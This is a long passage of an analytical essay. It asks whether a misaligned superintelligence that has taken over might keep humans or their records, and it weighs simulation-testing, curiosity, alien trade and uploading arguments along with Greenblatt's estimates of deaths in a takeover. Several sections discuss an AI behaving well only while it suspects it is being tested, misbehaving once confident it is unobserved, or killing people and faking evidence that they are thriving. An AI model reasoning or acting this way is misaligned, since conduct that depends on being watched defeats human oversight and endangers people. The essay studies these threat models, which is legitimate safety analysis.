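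Turchin gives several reasons why an AI should take seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if advanced civilisations run enough simulations of minds like ours, most such minds are simulated. Turchin applies this to AIs and adds that later AIs would often simulate the creation of the first superintelligence to learn how it can go wrong. Developers would also want to test an AI in a simulation before releasing it, as would an AI that designed its own successor. In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed a public promise that if humans ever built a friendly AI, it would simulate rogue AIs and shut down those that destroyed humanity. A real rogue AI would then have to wonder whether it was one of the simulated ones. Turchin points out that it might doubt anyone could ever keep the promise.

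He then puts numbers on the argument. He gives the AI a probability of at least 0.5 of being in a simulation, 0.1 that such a simulation is testing its behaviour, and 0.1 that the test is mainly about whether it harms its creators:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005

By this estimate, the AI should be willing to use up to 0.5% of its resources to pass the test. Turchin thinks that treating humans well would take less than a millionth of its resources, so the expected benefit is more than 5,000 times what the AI would give up. The probabilities are guesses, but the conclusion holds even if all three are ten times smaller. The AI should then be willing to use up to five millionths of its resources, which is still more than five times what it would need. The argument assumes that the AI loses everything if it fails the test and that the testers want it to be kind to humans.

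Critics say such long-shot arguments can also support the opposite conclusion. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, and a standard reply is that some other god might punish us for believing. Similarly, the people running the simulation might want an efficient paperclip factory and switch off any AI that wastes matter on space habitats. Turchin replies that wrongly killing humanity is a worse mistake than wrongly sparing it, because an AI that spares people can still kill them later if it finds a good reason, while killing them gives up that choice. He adds that sparing humanity requires no action, unlike what Pascal asks of people.

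His point about irreversibility is good, but it assumes that the AI will get another chance, which it won't if the testers punish hesitation. Sparing humanity also isn't quite the same as doing nothing if it means building a habitat or leaving Earth alone. The stronger reason to think the possibilities don't cancel is that anyone planning to release an AI would have a reason to test it for violence towards its makers. A test that rewards killing them is possible, but harder to explain.

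Donald Hobson, who commented on an early draft, raised a different objection. An AI that cares only about the real world would act as if its world were real, because nothing it did in a simulation would matter to it. Turchin's best reply is that developers may decide whether to release an AI by watching what it does in the simulation. An AI that wants to make real paperclips would then have a reason to behave well there, because its developers wouldn't release it otherwise. This works as long as the AI can't tell which world it is in. As it became more capable, it might find out, or at least become confident enough to risk misbehaving. Turchin suggests that testers could mislead it about its own power, so that even an AI that seemed to rule a galaxy couldn't be certain its world was real.

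The argument gives an AI much less reason to preserve records than to preserve people. An AI that killed everyone would presumably fail a test of how it treated its creators, even if it kept a perfect library. To pass, it would have to keep them alive and reasonably well.

### Are humans ever the best tool for the job?

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think this approach is backwards. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people begin with an outcome they like and then invent reasons why an AI would want it too. They say an AI would start with its own goal and look for the most efficient way to achieve it, and that for almost any goal, that way would not involve happy, healthy, free people. Turchin, who offers around 40 arguments for sparing humanity, looks vulnerable to this criticism.

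Yudkowsky and Soares say that in chess, a human and an AI working together beat a human alone but lose to the AI alone. They also say that doctors who combine their own judgement with an AI's often diagnose patients less accurately than the AI alone. Some people reply that a superintelligence would still benefit from a variety of perspectives. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it could design AI minds that were more varied than humans and used less energy.

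Turchin's own examples tend to support them. He suggests that humans could sort garbage, but admits that nanotechnology could do it more cheaply. Even where living people were the best option, the AI might need very few. He estimates that a space base for a small group would weigh several thousand tonnes or less, which is tens of millions of times lighter than the habitat for everyone. He also suggests that an AI might want some humans for experiments on consciousness, but it would have no practical reason to keep 8 billion for that.

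The objection is weaker against records, because the original evidence is often the only way to learn contingent facts. An AI can replace a human chess partner with a better player because it needs only good moves from the partner. An invented medieval tax roll could be more detailed and easier to read than the original, but the AI couldn't use it to find out who lived in the village.

The AI might still have no use for those facts, and Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly say that an interest in medieval villages is the kind of thing humans hope an AI will have. But they ask whether keeping people would be the best use of the resources people need. People need a lot, while the tax roll takes up a few kilobytes in an archive that weighs less than a milligram.

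Brain scans fall in between. Every scan would contain things found nowhere else, such as what a particular midwife remembered about her first delivery. But an AI that wanted to know how midwives make decisions would learn much more from the first hundred scans than from the next hundred thousand. If scanning took a lot of resources, it might stop after the first hundred.

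## Would it keep records or people out of curiosity?

A historian may read parish registers just because she wants to know who lived in a village. An AI that wanted knowledge for its own sake might keep human records, and people too, for the same reason, even if it had no practical use for them.

Elon Musk has built a safety plan on this idea. When he launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he said its purpose was to understand the universe and that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", as Fortune (2023) reported.

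### Why Musk thinks a curious AI would spare us

In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) quotes Musk, who expected a curious AI to favour humanity because humanity is "much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. Musk thought this was safer than programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that teaching an AI to be good would teach it what being bad involves, so a small fault could turn it into its opposite. Alexander answers that OpenAI trained ChatGPT very hard to be anti-Nazi and he has never seen it flip. He adds that if such flips did happen, Musk's curious AI could flip too, and come to prefer boring moon dust to interesting cities.

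Musk has kept to the plan since. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that he said in July 2025 that AI would "most likely" be good for mankind, though he wanted to be there to see it even if it wasn't. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see where humanity goes next. He argued that killing everyone would gain it only a minuscule number of extra robots, all identical, and lose it "the information associated with humanity". He pointed out that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead. He also said that these were only probabilities, and that he didn't expect humans to control anything vastly more intelligent than themselves.

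In an interview broadcast in October 2026, Musk again suggested that a curious AI might prefer to see humanity keep developing and spread to other planets, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026) reports that in December he also suggested a practical reason to keep humans, who could serve as a safeguard if digital systems proved vulnerable. This resembles Vinge's idea of humanity as a backup.

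Musk's comparison with extra robots is somewhat persuasive. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, whose goal always favours more paperclips, a curious AI would probably learn much less from its trillionth identical telescope than from its first. If it already controlled most of the solar system, it might learn more from Turchin's space habitat than from extra telescopes made with the same material.

But the AI could also build something new. When Patel asked why it wouldn't find the robots more interesting than humans, Musk's answer relied on the robots being identical. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that an AI that cared about variety could make its robots different from each other. He also notes that it is easiest to predict where humanity will go if it goes nowhere. Musk compares people with rocks, but an AI deciding what to do with Earth would compare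 people with everything it could make from the same atoms.

### Would a superintelligence be curious anyway?

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have to investigate to avoid missing things it needed to know, but would not have to value discovery for its own sake. It could instead calculate the value of information, meaning how much a piece of information is likely to help with its other goals.

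Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI whose only goal is to make titanium cubes, and which notices a discoloured patch of ground. Digging would use resources that could make one cube. If the AI estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding ore worth 5,000 cubes, digging yields five cubes on average, so it digs. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the average is only half a cube, so it doesn't. They add that such an AI could learn from experience how often odd-looking patches turn out to matter. It could then investigate things with no obvious use, as curious people do, without any fondness for finding things out.

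An AI like this stops investigating when the answers no longer help it achieve its goals. In one example, a superintelligence's goal is to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It spends a million years and uses a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then turns the remaining galaxies into the winning cheesecake. A person would find this unbearably boring, but avoiding boredom isn't one of the AI's goals.

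Yudkowsky and Soares allow that language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, but they think an AI with a basic drive to explore might replace it with the more efficient calculation. This seems right if the AI explores only to get something else. But they also argue that the cube-maker would refuse to turn itself into a happiness-seeker, because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would refuse to give up its curiosity. So a curious superintelligence is possible, but we can't assume that intelligence alone would produce one.

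### Could developers make it curious?

Under Musk's plan, xAI would try to train its AI to be curious. Alexander doubts that anyone knows how. Developers could reward an AI whenever it did something that looked curious, and it might go on to uncover Mayan cities in Guatemala and send probes to Neptune's moons. But its real goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve that goal by emptying the solar system, since there would be no atoms left to locate.

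xAI has already had trouble with a much simpler version of the task. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe what happened when its chatbot, Grok, received an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. An instruction to a chatbot is a much cruder tool than training, so the episode says little about what a superintelligence would want. It does show that asking a model for the truth doesn't reliably produce it.

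Researchers have also tried to write curiosity as a formula. In the simplest version, an agent predicts what it will see next, and the program gives it a larger reward the more wrong its prediction was. This draws the agent towards unfamiliar places, which is useful in a video game where points are rare.

We can measure the agent's surprise in bits, as with the compression codes described earlier. Suppose it reads a parish register with 1,000 entries:

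- On the first reading, it gives each correct entry a probability of 1 in 1,024. That is 10 bits of surprise per entry, for a total reward of 10,000.
- On the second reading, it gives each correct entry a probability of 1 in 4. That is 2 bits per entry, for a total of 2,000.
- By the third reading, it knows the register by heart. Nothing surprises it, and the reward is zero.

Every later reading also earns nothing. If a television next to the register shows one of 1,024 pictures at random each second, the agent can never have better than a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing the next one. Each new picture therefore earns 10 bits however long the agent watches, so it will abandon the register for the television.

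Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues tested it by placing a television in a simulated maze and letting the agent change the channel to a random picture. Agents with the television learned to reach the goal much more slowly. Alexander imagines the same failure in a superintelligence. If its definition of curiosity depended on complexity, it might replace humans with random noise, which is more complex than we are. He calls this scenario exaggerated but suspects that something boring would satisfy most formal definitions of curiosity better than people do.

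The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a formula that rewards an agent for finding shorter ways to describe its stored observations. The reward is the number of bits each improvement saves. If the agent shrinks the register from 10,000 bits to 6,000 by noticing that sons often share their fathers' names, its reward is 4,000. If it then gets down to 5,500 by noticing that most weddings took place after the harvest, it receives another 500. Once no shorter description exists, it receives nothing more. Descriptions of random pictures never get shorter, so the agent ignores the television from the start.

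With either formula, a fixed archive eventually stops producing reward. Schmidhuber's agent would still keep it, because the agent is designed to store everything so that it can measure an improvement by testing it on old observations, which is the only way it can do so. A physicist may find a new pattern in century-old measurements, and a curious AI might do the same with the register.

People, unlike an archive, keep producing new material. Next year's songs aren't in any library yet, so curiosity could give an AI a reason to keep people alive even if it had all their records. In the practical case, by contrast, a good enough copy makes the original less useful. But curiosity would remain a reason to keep people only as long as the AI learned something from the new songs that it hadn't learned from the old ones.

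### What might it do with people it found interesting?

Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, Alexander writes, but their curiosity is rarely good for the flies. An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Even if flourishing did interest it, it would eventually learn what it wanted to know. Scientists have sometimes set up colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen, and then gone back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

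The AI might also be interested in the wrong parts of us. Alexander suggests that if our fingerprints turned out to be more complex and unpredictable than our cooking, it might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed us sludge. After a thousand years of studying humans, it might prefer to study intelligent lizards instead.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*. They mention that Schmidhuber expected an AI that loved simple explanations to love humans, because humans are good at finding them. They ask us to imagine an AI that loved symmetry instead. Humans are fairly symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange our atoms into something more symmetrical. If it somehow thought that humans were the best possible shape, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the clones using as few resources as possible. Farmers who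 wanted eggs treated chickens in much this way, because they had no better source of eggs and keeping chickens free and healthy wasn't the cheapest way to get them.

Their farm example also weakens Musk's comparison with chimpanzees. They point out that pressure to treat chickens better comes from people who care about chickens. The people who protect chimpanzees presumably care about chimpanzees too, and would keep protecting them even if biologists had nothing left to learn from them. Musk's AI would need to care about people in the same way, as well as being curious about them.

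### Could a model of humanity replace it?

Alexander expects a maximally curious superintelligence to scan everyone, destroy the originals and experiment on simulations, most of them crude. *AI Needs Us?*, an essay on a web forum, argues that this would defeat the AI's purpose, because no simulation can fully replace the people it represents.

The essay assumes that a superintelligence wants to learn as much as possible. It argues that an AI's model of humanity would leave out some of humanity, as a map leaves out some of the city. It supports this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a million coin tosses usually have no description much shorter than the full list. If human lives are more like the coin tosses, the AI can't reduce them to a short description.

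The AI might also be unable to work out in advance what people will do. Predicting the ninth collision on a billiard table means accounting for the gravity of someone standing nearby, because tiny errors grow with every collision. The author thinks human society may be just as sensitive. If so, the only way to find out what it does is to let it run, and an AI that destroyed humanity would lose knowledge it couldn't get any other way.

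Even if all this is true, the AI might not keep us. An imperfect model gives it a reason to keep the originals only if what the model misses is worth more to it than anything else it could learn with the same resources. One commenter on the essay pointed out that the only way to know more digits of pi is to keep computing them. The same reasoning would have the AI turn everything, including people, into computers for calculating pi.

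The author replied that a superintelligence would rather study complex things like humanity than simple ones like pi. That answer works for pi, which a short program can generate, but not for a Geiger counter. The exact timing of the counter's clicks is random, so no model can replace it either, and by Kolmogorov's measure a long enough recording is more complex than any human life. Yet few people would expect an AI to set aside a planet for Geiger counters because of that complexity.

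The essay also treats data that can't be compressed as if it couldn't be copied. A list of coin tosses can't be compressed, but anyone can copy it, and the AI could store a full brain scan the same way. A running copy would soon diverge from the original, but it would still show how a human behaves. If the AI wanted to know what people are like, a copy that became a baker could teach it as much as an original who became a dentist. The AI would need the original only to learn what that particular person did next.

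The author makes a stronger argument that the AI would need real people to check its simulations against. A model of the world economy might work well until an invention or cultural change that nobody had thought to include. But another commenter pointed out that once the AI had calibrated its simulations, it would no longer need the people.

The essay also makes the ethical argument that a simulation detailed enough to be accurate might contain conscious people, and that switching it off would kill them. Alexander doubts that a merely curious AI would care. An AI that did care would have a reason to spare the original people, whether or not it was curious.

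### What would a curious AI keep?

The AI would very probably keep records. They take up almost no room, and it might want to test future theories against them. Yudkowsky and Soares, who mostly expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, accept in *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that it might keep a record of us, such as brains preserved in amber or a file describing how our atoms had been arranged.

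Curiosity would give it less reason to keep everyone alive. A random sample of 10,000 people is enough to estimate how common a trait is to within about one percentage point, and keeping the other 7.99999 billion would only remove the remaining error. But 10,000 people couldn't produce a stock market or a world war, so an AI interested in societies would need many more, and might want several societies to compare.

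For most experiments, running copies of people would suit the AI better than studying living people, because it could repeat the same afternoon a thousand times, changing one remark each time. It might not need to know whether the copies would be the same people as the originals.

A free society could still show the AI what people do when nobody interferes, which captives couldn't. Even then, the AI might not leave us alone on Earth. The commenter who raised calibration suggested that an AI might use thousands of real planets, each with real people living under an artificial sky. Those people might be free in their daily lives, but only until the AI had learned enough or thought of a more interesting use for the planet.

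## Would it seek contact with other civilisations?

Turchin suggested that human history could help an AI predict what aliens it might meet in space. Tim Tyler, a regular commenter on LessWrong, had made a similar argument in 2012 in reply to *Wanted: "The AIs will need humans" arguments*. He claimed that a broad range of superintelligences, though not all, would preserve their history, study their own origins intensely and simulate them to prepare for such meetings. He thought this applied even to an AI that only wanted to maximise the number of gold atoms.

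### What could human history tell it about aliens?

Tyler's argument works only if the AI is unsure what aliens are like, aliens matter to its goal, and human history reduces its uncertainty about them. The first two conditions seem likely. A gold maximiser, for example, could lose whole galaxies to a stronger alien rival. The third condition is harder to show.

Suppose the AI wants to know what share of the species that build a superintelligence lose control of it. If it starts by treating every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, its best estimate is one half. Humanity's case, in which the builders did lose control, raises that to two thirds. Ten such cases would raise it to eleven twelfths, but the AI has only one, and studying human records more closely won't give it another. It also can't learn from its own history how often a species gets as far as building an AI, because every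 AI comes from a species that did.

Close study could still reveal why the builders lost control. If the cause was competition between companies, the AI could ask whether aliens would compete in the same way. It could also simulate history with changes, but a simulation based on only one society might repeat that society's quirks in every run.

One commenter asked Tyler why human history would be a better guide to aliens than other AIs, which might be far more varied than humans, or new forms of life that the AI could create and experiment on. Tyler replied that history is irreplaceable if lost, and that it might take billions of years to exhaust what humans could reveal about aliens, though he admitted he could be wrong about some of this. His reply is a good reason to keep the records, but it doesn't show that studying them would teach the AI more than the alternatives would.

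Another commenter accepted the argument but expected the modelling to use only a tiny part of an interstellar civilisation's resources, since each extra round would produce fewer useful insights. He added that the modelling wouldn't protect anyone's quality of life, because an accurate simulation of history would contain many short and miserable lives.

Tyler also conceded that human history would matter less to the AI once it had met advanced aliens. But the aliens might then want that history.

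### Could it sell the record of Earth?

Aliens who wanted to understand how civilisations develop would also have few examples to study. They couldn't deduce Earth's history, so an AI that had kept a record of it would have information they couldn't get elsewhere.

In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the most plausible story they know in which humanity goes on living after a superintelligence takes over. The AI keeps records of the people who once lived and sends out probes to harvest the stars. The probes meet distant aliens defended by their own superintelligence, which gives the AI a reason to trade with them instead of robbing them. Some of the aliens buy a copy of the records and use it to run digital humans for their own purposes. It would then be debatable whether "everyone died" is technically true, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't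 consider this a happy ending.

We can estimate what a buyer would have to pay. Suppose the AI sees a one-in-a-million chance of ever making a sale, and values everything by its weight in metal. The price then has to be at least a million times the weight of whatever it keeps:

- The text of the web, stored in 0.7 milligrams of DNA, would have to sell for 0.7 kilograms of metal.
- The simplest brain scans of everyone alive, which would weigh 3.8 tonnes, would have to sell for 3.8 million tonnes, about the weight of a solid iron asteroid 100 metres across.
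- Living people in Turchin's space habitat, at 10^11 tonnes, would have to sell for 10^17 tonnes, more than a third of the weight of Vesta, one of the largest asteroids.

On these figures, which leave out scanning and upkeep, a remote chance of trade could justify keeping the text and possibly the scans. It would be a much weaker reason to keep people alive, particularly if buyers would accept copies.

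A buyer would also need some assurance that the record was genuine. A superintelligence could forge convincing records for a whole planet, including its parish registers, and if forgeries sold as well as the originals, it wouldn't need to keep the originals. Buyers who suspected this would offer very little unless they could check the record against something harder to fake, such as light that left Earth before the AI existed.

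### How long would it have to wait for a buyer?

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that we can't see any aliens to help estimate when we could meet them. It models "grabby" civilisations, which all expand at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until another civilisation displaces them.

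To model when such civilisations appear, Hanson and his co-authors assume that life has to pass several hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them within a time T is then proportional to T^n, where n is the number of hard steps. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 (2^6) times as likely to complete them all.

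They estimate n from the history of Earth. On the rare planets where life completes every step in time, the steps tend to take equal amounts of time, and about the same amount is left over at the end. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about five parts, and so about four steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which by the same method implies 12 or 13 steps. They choose six as a cautious middle value.

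Some stars will shine for trillions of years, so by this rule most advanced life should appear long after us. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by arguing that grabby civilisations will eventually fill the universe, so any species that sees an empty sky must have evolved before then.

An empty sky also suggests that civilisations expand fast. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a civilisation that set out from a billion light years away at 80% of the speed of light would take 1.25 billion years to reach us. Its light would take 1 billion years, so we could see it for only the last 250 million years of its journey. At 20% of the speed of light, it would be visible for 4 billion years, so we would probably have noticed one by now.

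With these inputs, the model implies that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. *To Beat Aliens We Must Become Aliens*, on Hanson's site, gives a guess of "perhaps a few hundred million years". An AI that wanted to sell the record of Earth would have to preserve it until then. If it recopied a DNA archive every 300,000 years, the age of the oldest readable bear DNA mentioned earlier, it would make about 670 copies before the earliest of these dates, which is very little work for a machine that controls a solar system.

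A civilisation that never expanded could be closer, but such civilisations are also rare in the model. We should expect our galaxy to have had even one other quiet civilisation only if fewer than about one in 10,000 of them ever turn grabby.

Critics doubt that expansion would be so easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machine industry could spread between the stars leaving only faint traces, so an empty-looking sky would be weak evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and his co-authors allow for this, but say that if aliens change their regions only subtly, they may also be expanding more slowly, and that astronomers should look for long circular arcs where one region borders another. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors*, an essay on a web forum, adds that their model relies on disputed reasoning about whether we are typical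 observers, and neglects what Magnus Vinding calls "silent cosmic rulers", who could dominate a region without showing themselves. If the critics are right, the first buyer could be much nearer than the model implies.

### Could it trade with minds it never meets?

Some philosophers think two agents could cooperate without exchanging a signal if each could predict what the other would do. They call this acausal trade.

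Imagine a paperclip maximiser that has taken over Earth, and an archivist AI in a galaxy so distant that nothing can travel between them. The archivist wants histories preserved anywhere in the universe, and the maximiser wants paperclips anywhere in the universe. Each can do the other a favour that costs it 1 point and is worth 10 points to the other. The maximiser's total depends on both choices:

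| | Archivist makes paperclips | Archivist makes none |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser keeps Earth's records | 9 | −1 |
| Maximiser discards them | 10 | 0 |

The maximiser scores one point more by discarding the records, whatever the archivist does. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action will cause, so the maximiser should discard them. The archivist faces the same choice in reverse, so if both follow causal decision theory, each scores 0 when each could have scored 9.

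Now suppose the two AIs reason so similarly that their choices match 90% of the time. If the maximiser keeps the records, it can expect 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 points. If it discards them, it can expect 0.1 × 10 = 1 point, because the archivist has probably refused too. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the world, so the maximiser should keep the records whenever the chance of a match is above 55%. Functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were deciding for everyone who uses the same reasoning, often gives the same answer.

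The maximiser would have difficulty knowing that the archivist exists, because it has never observed it. For every distant AI that wants human records kept, there might be another that wants them destroyed. The maximiser would have to estimate which kinds of mind are common in the universe and what they tend to want. Studying its own origins could help. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, has suggested in a talk that superintelligences would simulate one another's origins to communicate. But the estimate would still depend heavily on one example, the maximiser's own origins. The maximiser might also conclude that its trading partners cared about something else, such as prime numbers, and spend its points on that.

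### Would it care what the neighbours think?

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom suggests that a new superintelligence might arrive in a universe that already has rules. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the beings, whatever they are, whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be older superintelligences, whoever is running our simulation if we are in one, or gods. Bostrom argues that humans have both moral and self-interested reasons to build an AI that respects the host's norms, and he expects a superintelligence to work out those norms better than we can.

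A misaligned AI could share the self-interested reason. If the host can punish newcomers or refuse to deal with them, even a paperclip maximiser should want to be on good terms with it. But we don't know what the host's norms would require. They might protect the species that built the AI, or treat it as an early stage of no particular importance. They might even forbid contact with young civilisations, and an AI that followed them would then keep quiet.

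*Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* argues that one likely norm among AIs is to spare their creators. Another AI that met ours might have been aligned with its own makers, and might treat an AI that had killed its makers as a threat. Under causal decision theory, our AI would spare us only while it expected to benefit from doing so. Under evidential decision theory, it might go either way, because killing us could also be good news, as a sign that it was the sort of ruthless maximiser that survives. The essay finds the case for sparing us strongest under functional decision theory, because an AI that spared its creators would in effect be choosing for every AI that reasoned as it did.

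That last step needs more support. A paperclip maximiser has no reason to care whether distant AIs spare their makers unless sparing them leads to more paperclips. It might, if the survivors or their AIs were willing to trade, but then the argument depends entirely on that trade.

A good reputation also requires evidence, and visitors might not be able to tell whether the people they met were flourishing or had been forced to appear happy. The essay acknowledges that it has no strong answer to this. If faking the evidence took fewer resources than looking after us, the AI might kill us and fake it, and visitors who expected this would ignore the evidence.

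Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AIs might not need such signals, because they could inspect each other's minds or jointly build a third AI that both trusted. The essay replies that letting a stranger inspect your mind could expose weaknesses to a more advanced and possibly deceptive opponent. That worry seems fair at a first meeting, but living creators would prove little unless the AI let visitors examine them freely, which also means giving strangers access.

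### Why might it stay silent?

The most obvious danger in sending a message is that a civilisation that receives it might attack. The Dark Forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, compares civilisations to hunters in a dark wood who shoot at any sound because they can't tell who is friendly. If two civilisations are 100 light years apart, a message and its reply take 200 years, during which the weaker one might overtake the stronger. Each therefore has some reason to strike first, so both have reason to hide. Wim Naudé, an economist at RWTH Aachen University, combines this hypothesis with the idea that advanced civilisations will feel compelled to colonise the galaxy, and argues that an alien AI could threaten humanity's existence. The same reasoning would apply to an AI on Earth that had outlived us.

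Staying silent may not hide the AI, however. Earth's atmosphere has carried chemical signs of life for hundreds of millions of years, and an AI that dismantled planets or surrounded the Sun with machinery would be easier to detect. Hiding makes most sense for an AI that is still small, or that never intends to expand.

Listening for signals from other civilisations also has dangers. Turchin has described how an AI might spread by radio, sending instructions that build a copy of the AI when a curious civilisation follows them. A signal travels faster than any ship, so an expanding AI could have a strong reason to contact strangers even if it had no interest in what they knew. Other AIs that had thought of this would refuse to run anything they received, though they could still read it.

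In *The Transcension Hypothesis* (2012), the futurist John Smart proposed that advanced civilisations turn inwards. Technology tends to do more with less space, matter and energy, and he expected this trend to end near black holes, which he considered ideal places to compute and learn. He also thought advanced civilisations would avoid broadcasting to younger ones, because shared advice would make them develop alike and leave less to learn from each. Turning inwards could appeal to an AI that valued knowledge, but a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to do it, because it couldn't fill a black hole with usable paperclips. Smart's proposal also has to hold for nearly every civilisation, because a few that kept expanding could spread across the visible universe.

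Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that advanced civilisations are asleep. To aestivate is to sleep through a hot season, and by their reckoning the universe is still far too hot. A computer that erases one bit of information has to release at least kT ln 2 joules of energy, where T is the temperature of its surroundings and k is a constant, about 1.4 × 10^−23. Physicists call this minimum Landauer's limit. It falls in proportion to temperature, and the radiation that fills space is cooling as the universe expands:

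- At today's 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, one joule can erase about 4 × 10^22 bits.
- At the lowest temperature the radiation in space will reach, about 2.7 × 10^−30 degrees, one joule can erase about 4 × 10^52 bits.

A civilisation could get about 10^30 times as much computation from the same energy by waiting about 1.4 trillion years. It could save much of that energy without waiting by using reversible computers, which don't erase their intermediate results, but it would still have to erase bits to correct errors and clear memory for reuse. Sandberg and colleagues imagine that it would expand early to secure its supply of matter, then shut almost everything down. They suggest that it would have little to gain from staying active, having mostly "seen it all". It would use so little energy that we would be unlikely to notice it, even though it wouldn't be deliberately hiding.

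Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found that the argument's calculation wrongly assumes a computer can only get rid of its disorder by releasing heat into the radiation of space. A computer can also transfer disorder to matter that is not yet as disordered as it could be, which is plentiful in today's universe. For example, it can let gas squeezed into one half of a container spread out, and erase one of its own bits for each bit of disorder the gas gains. This exchange rate doesn't improve as space gets colder, so a civilisation gains nothing by delaying the exchange.

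Sandberg and his co-authors had mentioned that an ordered reservoir could support computation, but supposed that a civilisation would have to do work to create one unless it found an untapped one. The rebuttal is persuasive because untapped reservoirs are everywhere, and it removes the main reason to sleep. An AI that slept anyway would also give up most of its chances to talk. As Sandberg and his co-authors note, the expansion of the universe will eventually make communication between distant regions impossible, so an AI that hoped to sell the record of Earth to another galaxy would need to do so before then.

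## Would people survive if their minds were stored or merged?

An AI that had scanned every human brain, whether to study the scans or to sell them to aliens, would have preserved much of what people know, but it might also have killed everyone. Whether the scanned people would count as survivors depends on what the AI does with the scans and on what it takes for a person to continue to exist, which philosophers still dispute.

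### What could it keep of one person?

Suppose the AI wants to keep the midwife from the earlier examples. It has five options:

| Form | What it keeps | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Living person | Her body, her mind and her ability to choose what she does next | Nothing, as long as she stays alive and free |
| Scan in storage | A description of her brain at one moment | Any thought or experience |
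| Running upload | Her memories, skills and character, in a mind that goes on thinking | Her body, and perhaps consciousness |
| Re-creation from records | Whatever her letters, recordings and friends revealed | Everything she never expressed |
| Merged mind | The memories and skills that the larger mind has a use for | Her own point of view and her own aims |

A stored scan of a mind does nothing until a computer runs it, so it feels no boredom or fear while in storage.

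An AI would have to reconstruct people who died without a scan from records alone. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, calls this reconstructive uploading. He thinks a superintelligence might be able to reconstruct much of a person from their writings, videos, medical data and genes, plus the testimony of people who knew them. Human brains have a lot in common, so a little information about one person could rule out many possibilities for what their brain was like.

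It would still be very little information. Someone who wrote 1,000 words a day for 60 years would leave about 130 megabytes of text, while the simplest brain scan described earlier takes up 8 petabytes, about 60 million times as much. That exaggerates the gap, since much of the scan would be the same for anybody. But if the midwife once made a mistake at work and never told anyone, her records might be just as consistent with her never having made it. The AI would have to guess, and the re-creation would sincerely remember whatever the AI guessed.

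### How many people might die in a takeover?

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to quantify what would happen to people now alive if misaligned AIs seized power. He counts people as survivors if they agree to be uploaded or would accept it on reflection. Uploading people who would still object counts as killing them. So does changing someone without consent into an extremely different person, for example by rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI.

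Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Greenblatt thinks that an all-powerful AI with no reason to keep people alive would kill them, probably as a side effect of building factories. But he thinks it would lose very little by sparing them. Turchin measured the loss in tonnes of material, whereas Greenblatt thinks the main loss would be time. Moving everyone into shelters before the oceans boiled would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A delay loses resources because the universe is expanding and galaxies drift out of reach, but this happens over billions of years, so Greenblatt puts the loss at well under a billionth of what the AI could eventually reach. Leaving Earth in good condition would take more, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

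At those prices, a very weak motive could save us. The AI might care about people slightly, or someone else might pay it to spare them. Greenblatt thinks it 85% likely that some such motive exists. He sees a 20% chance that it wouldn't be enough, because the AI was in a hurry, was racing against other AIs, or never got round to such a tiny priority:

0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.7

He then raises this slightly, because the AI might care a lot about people or might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

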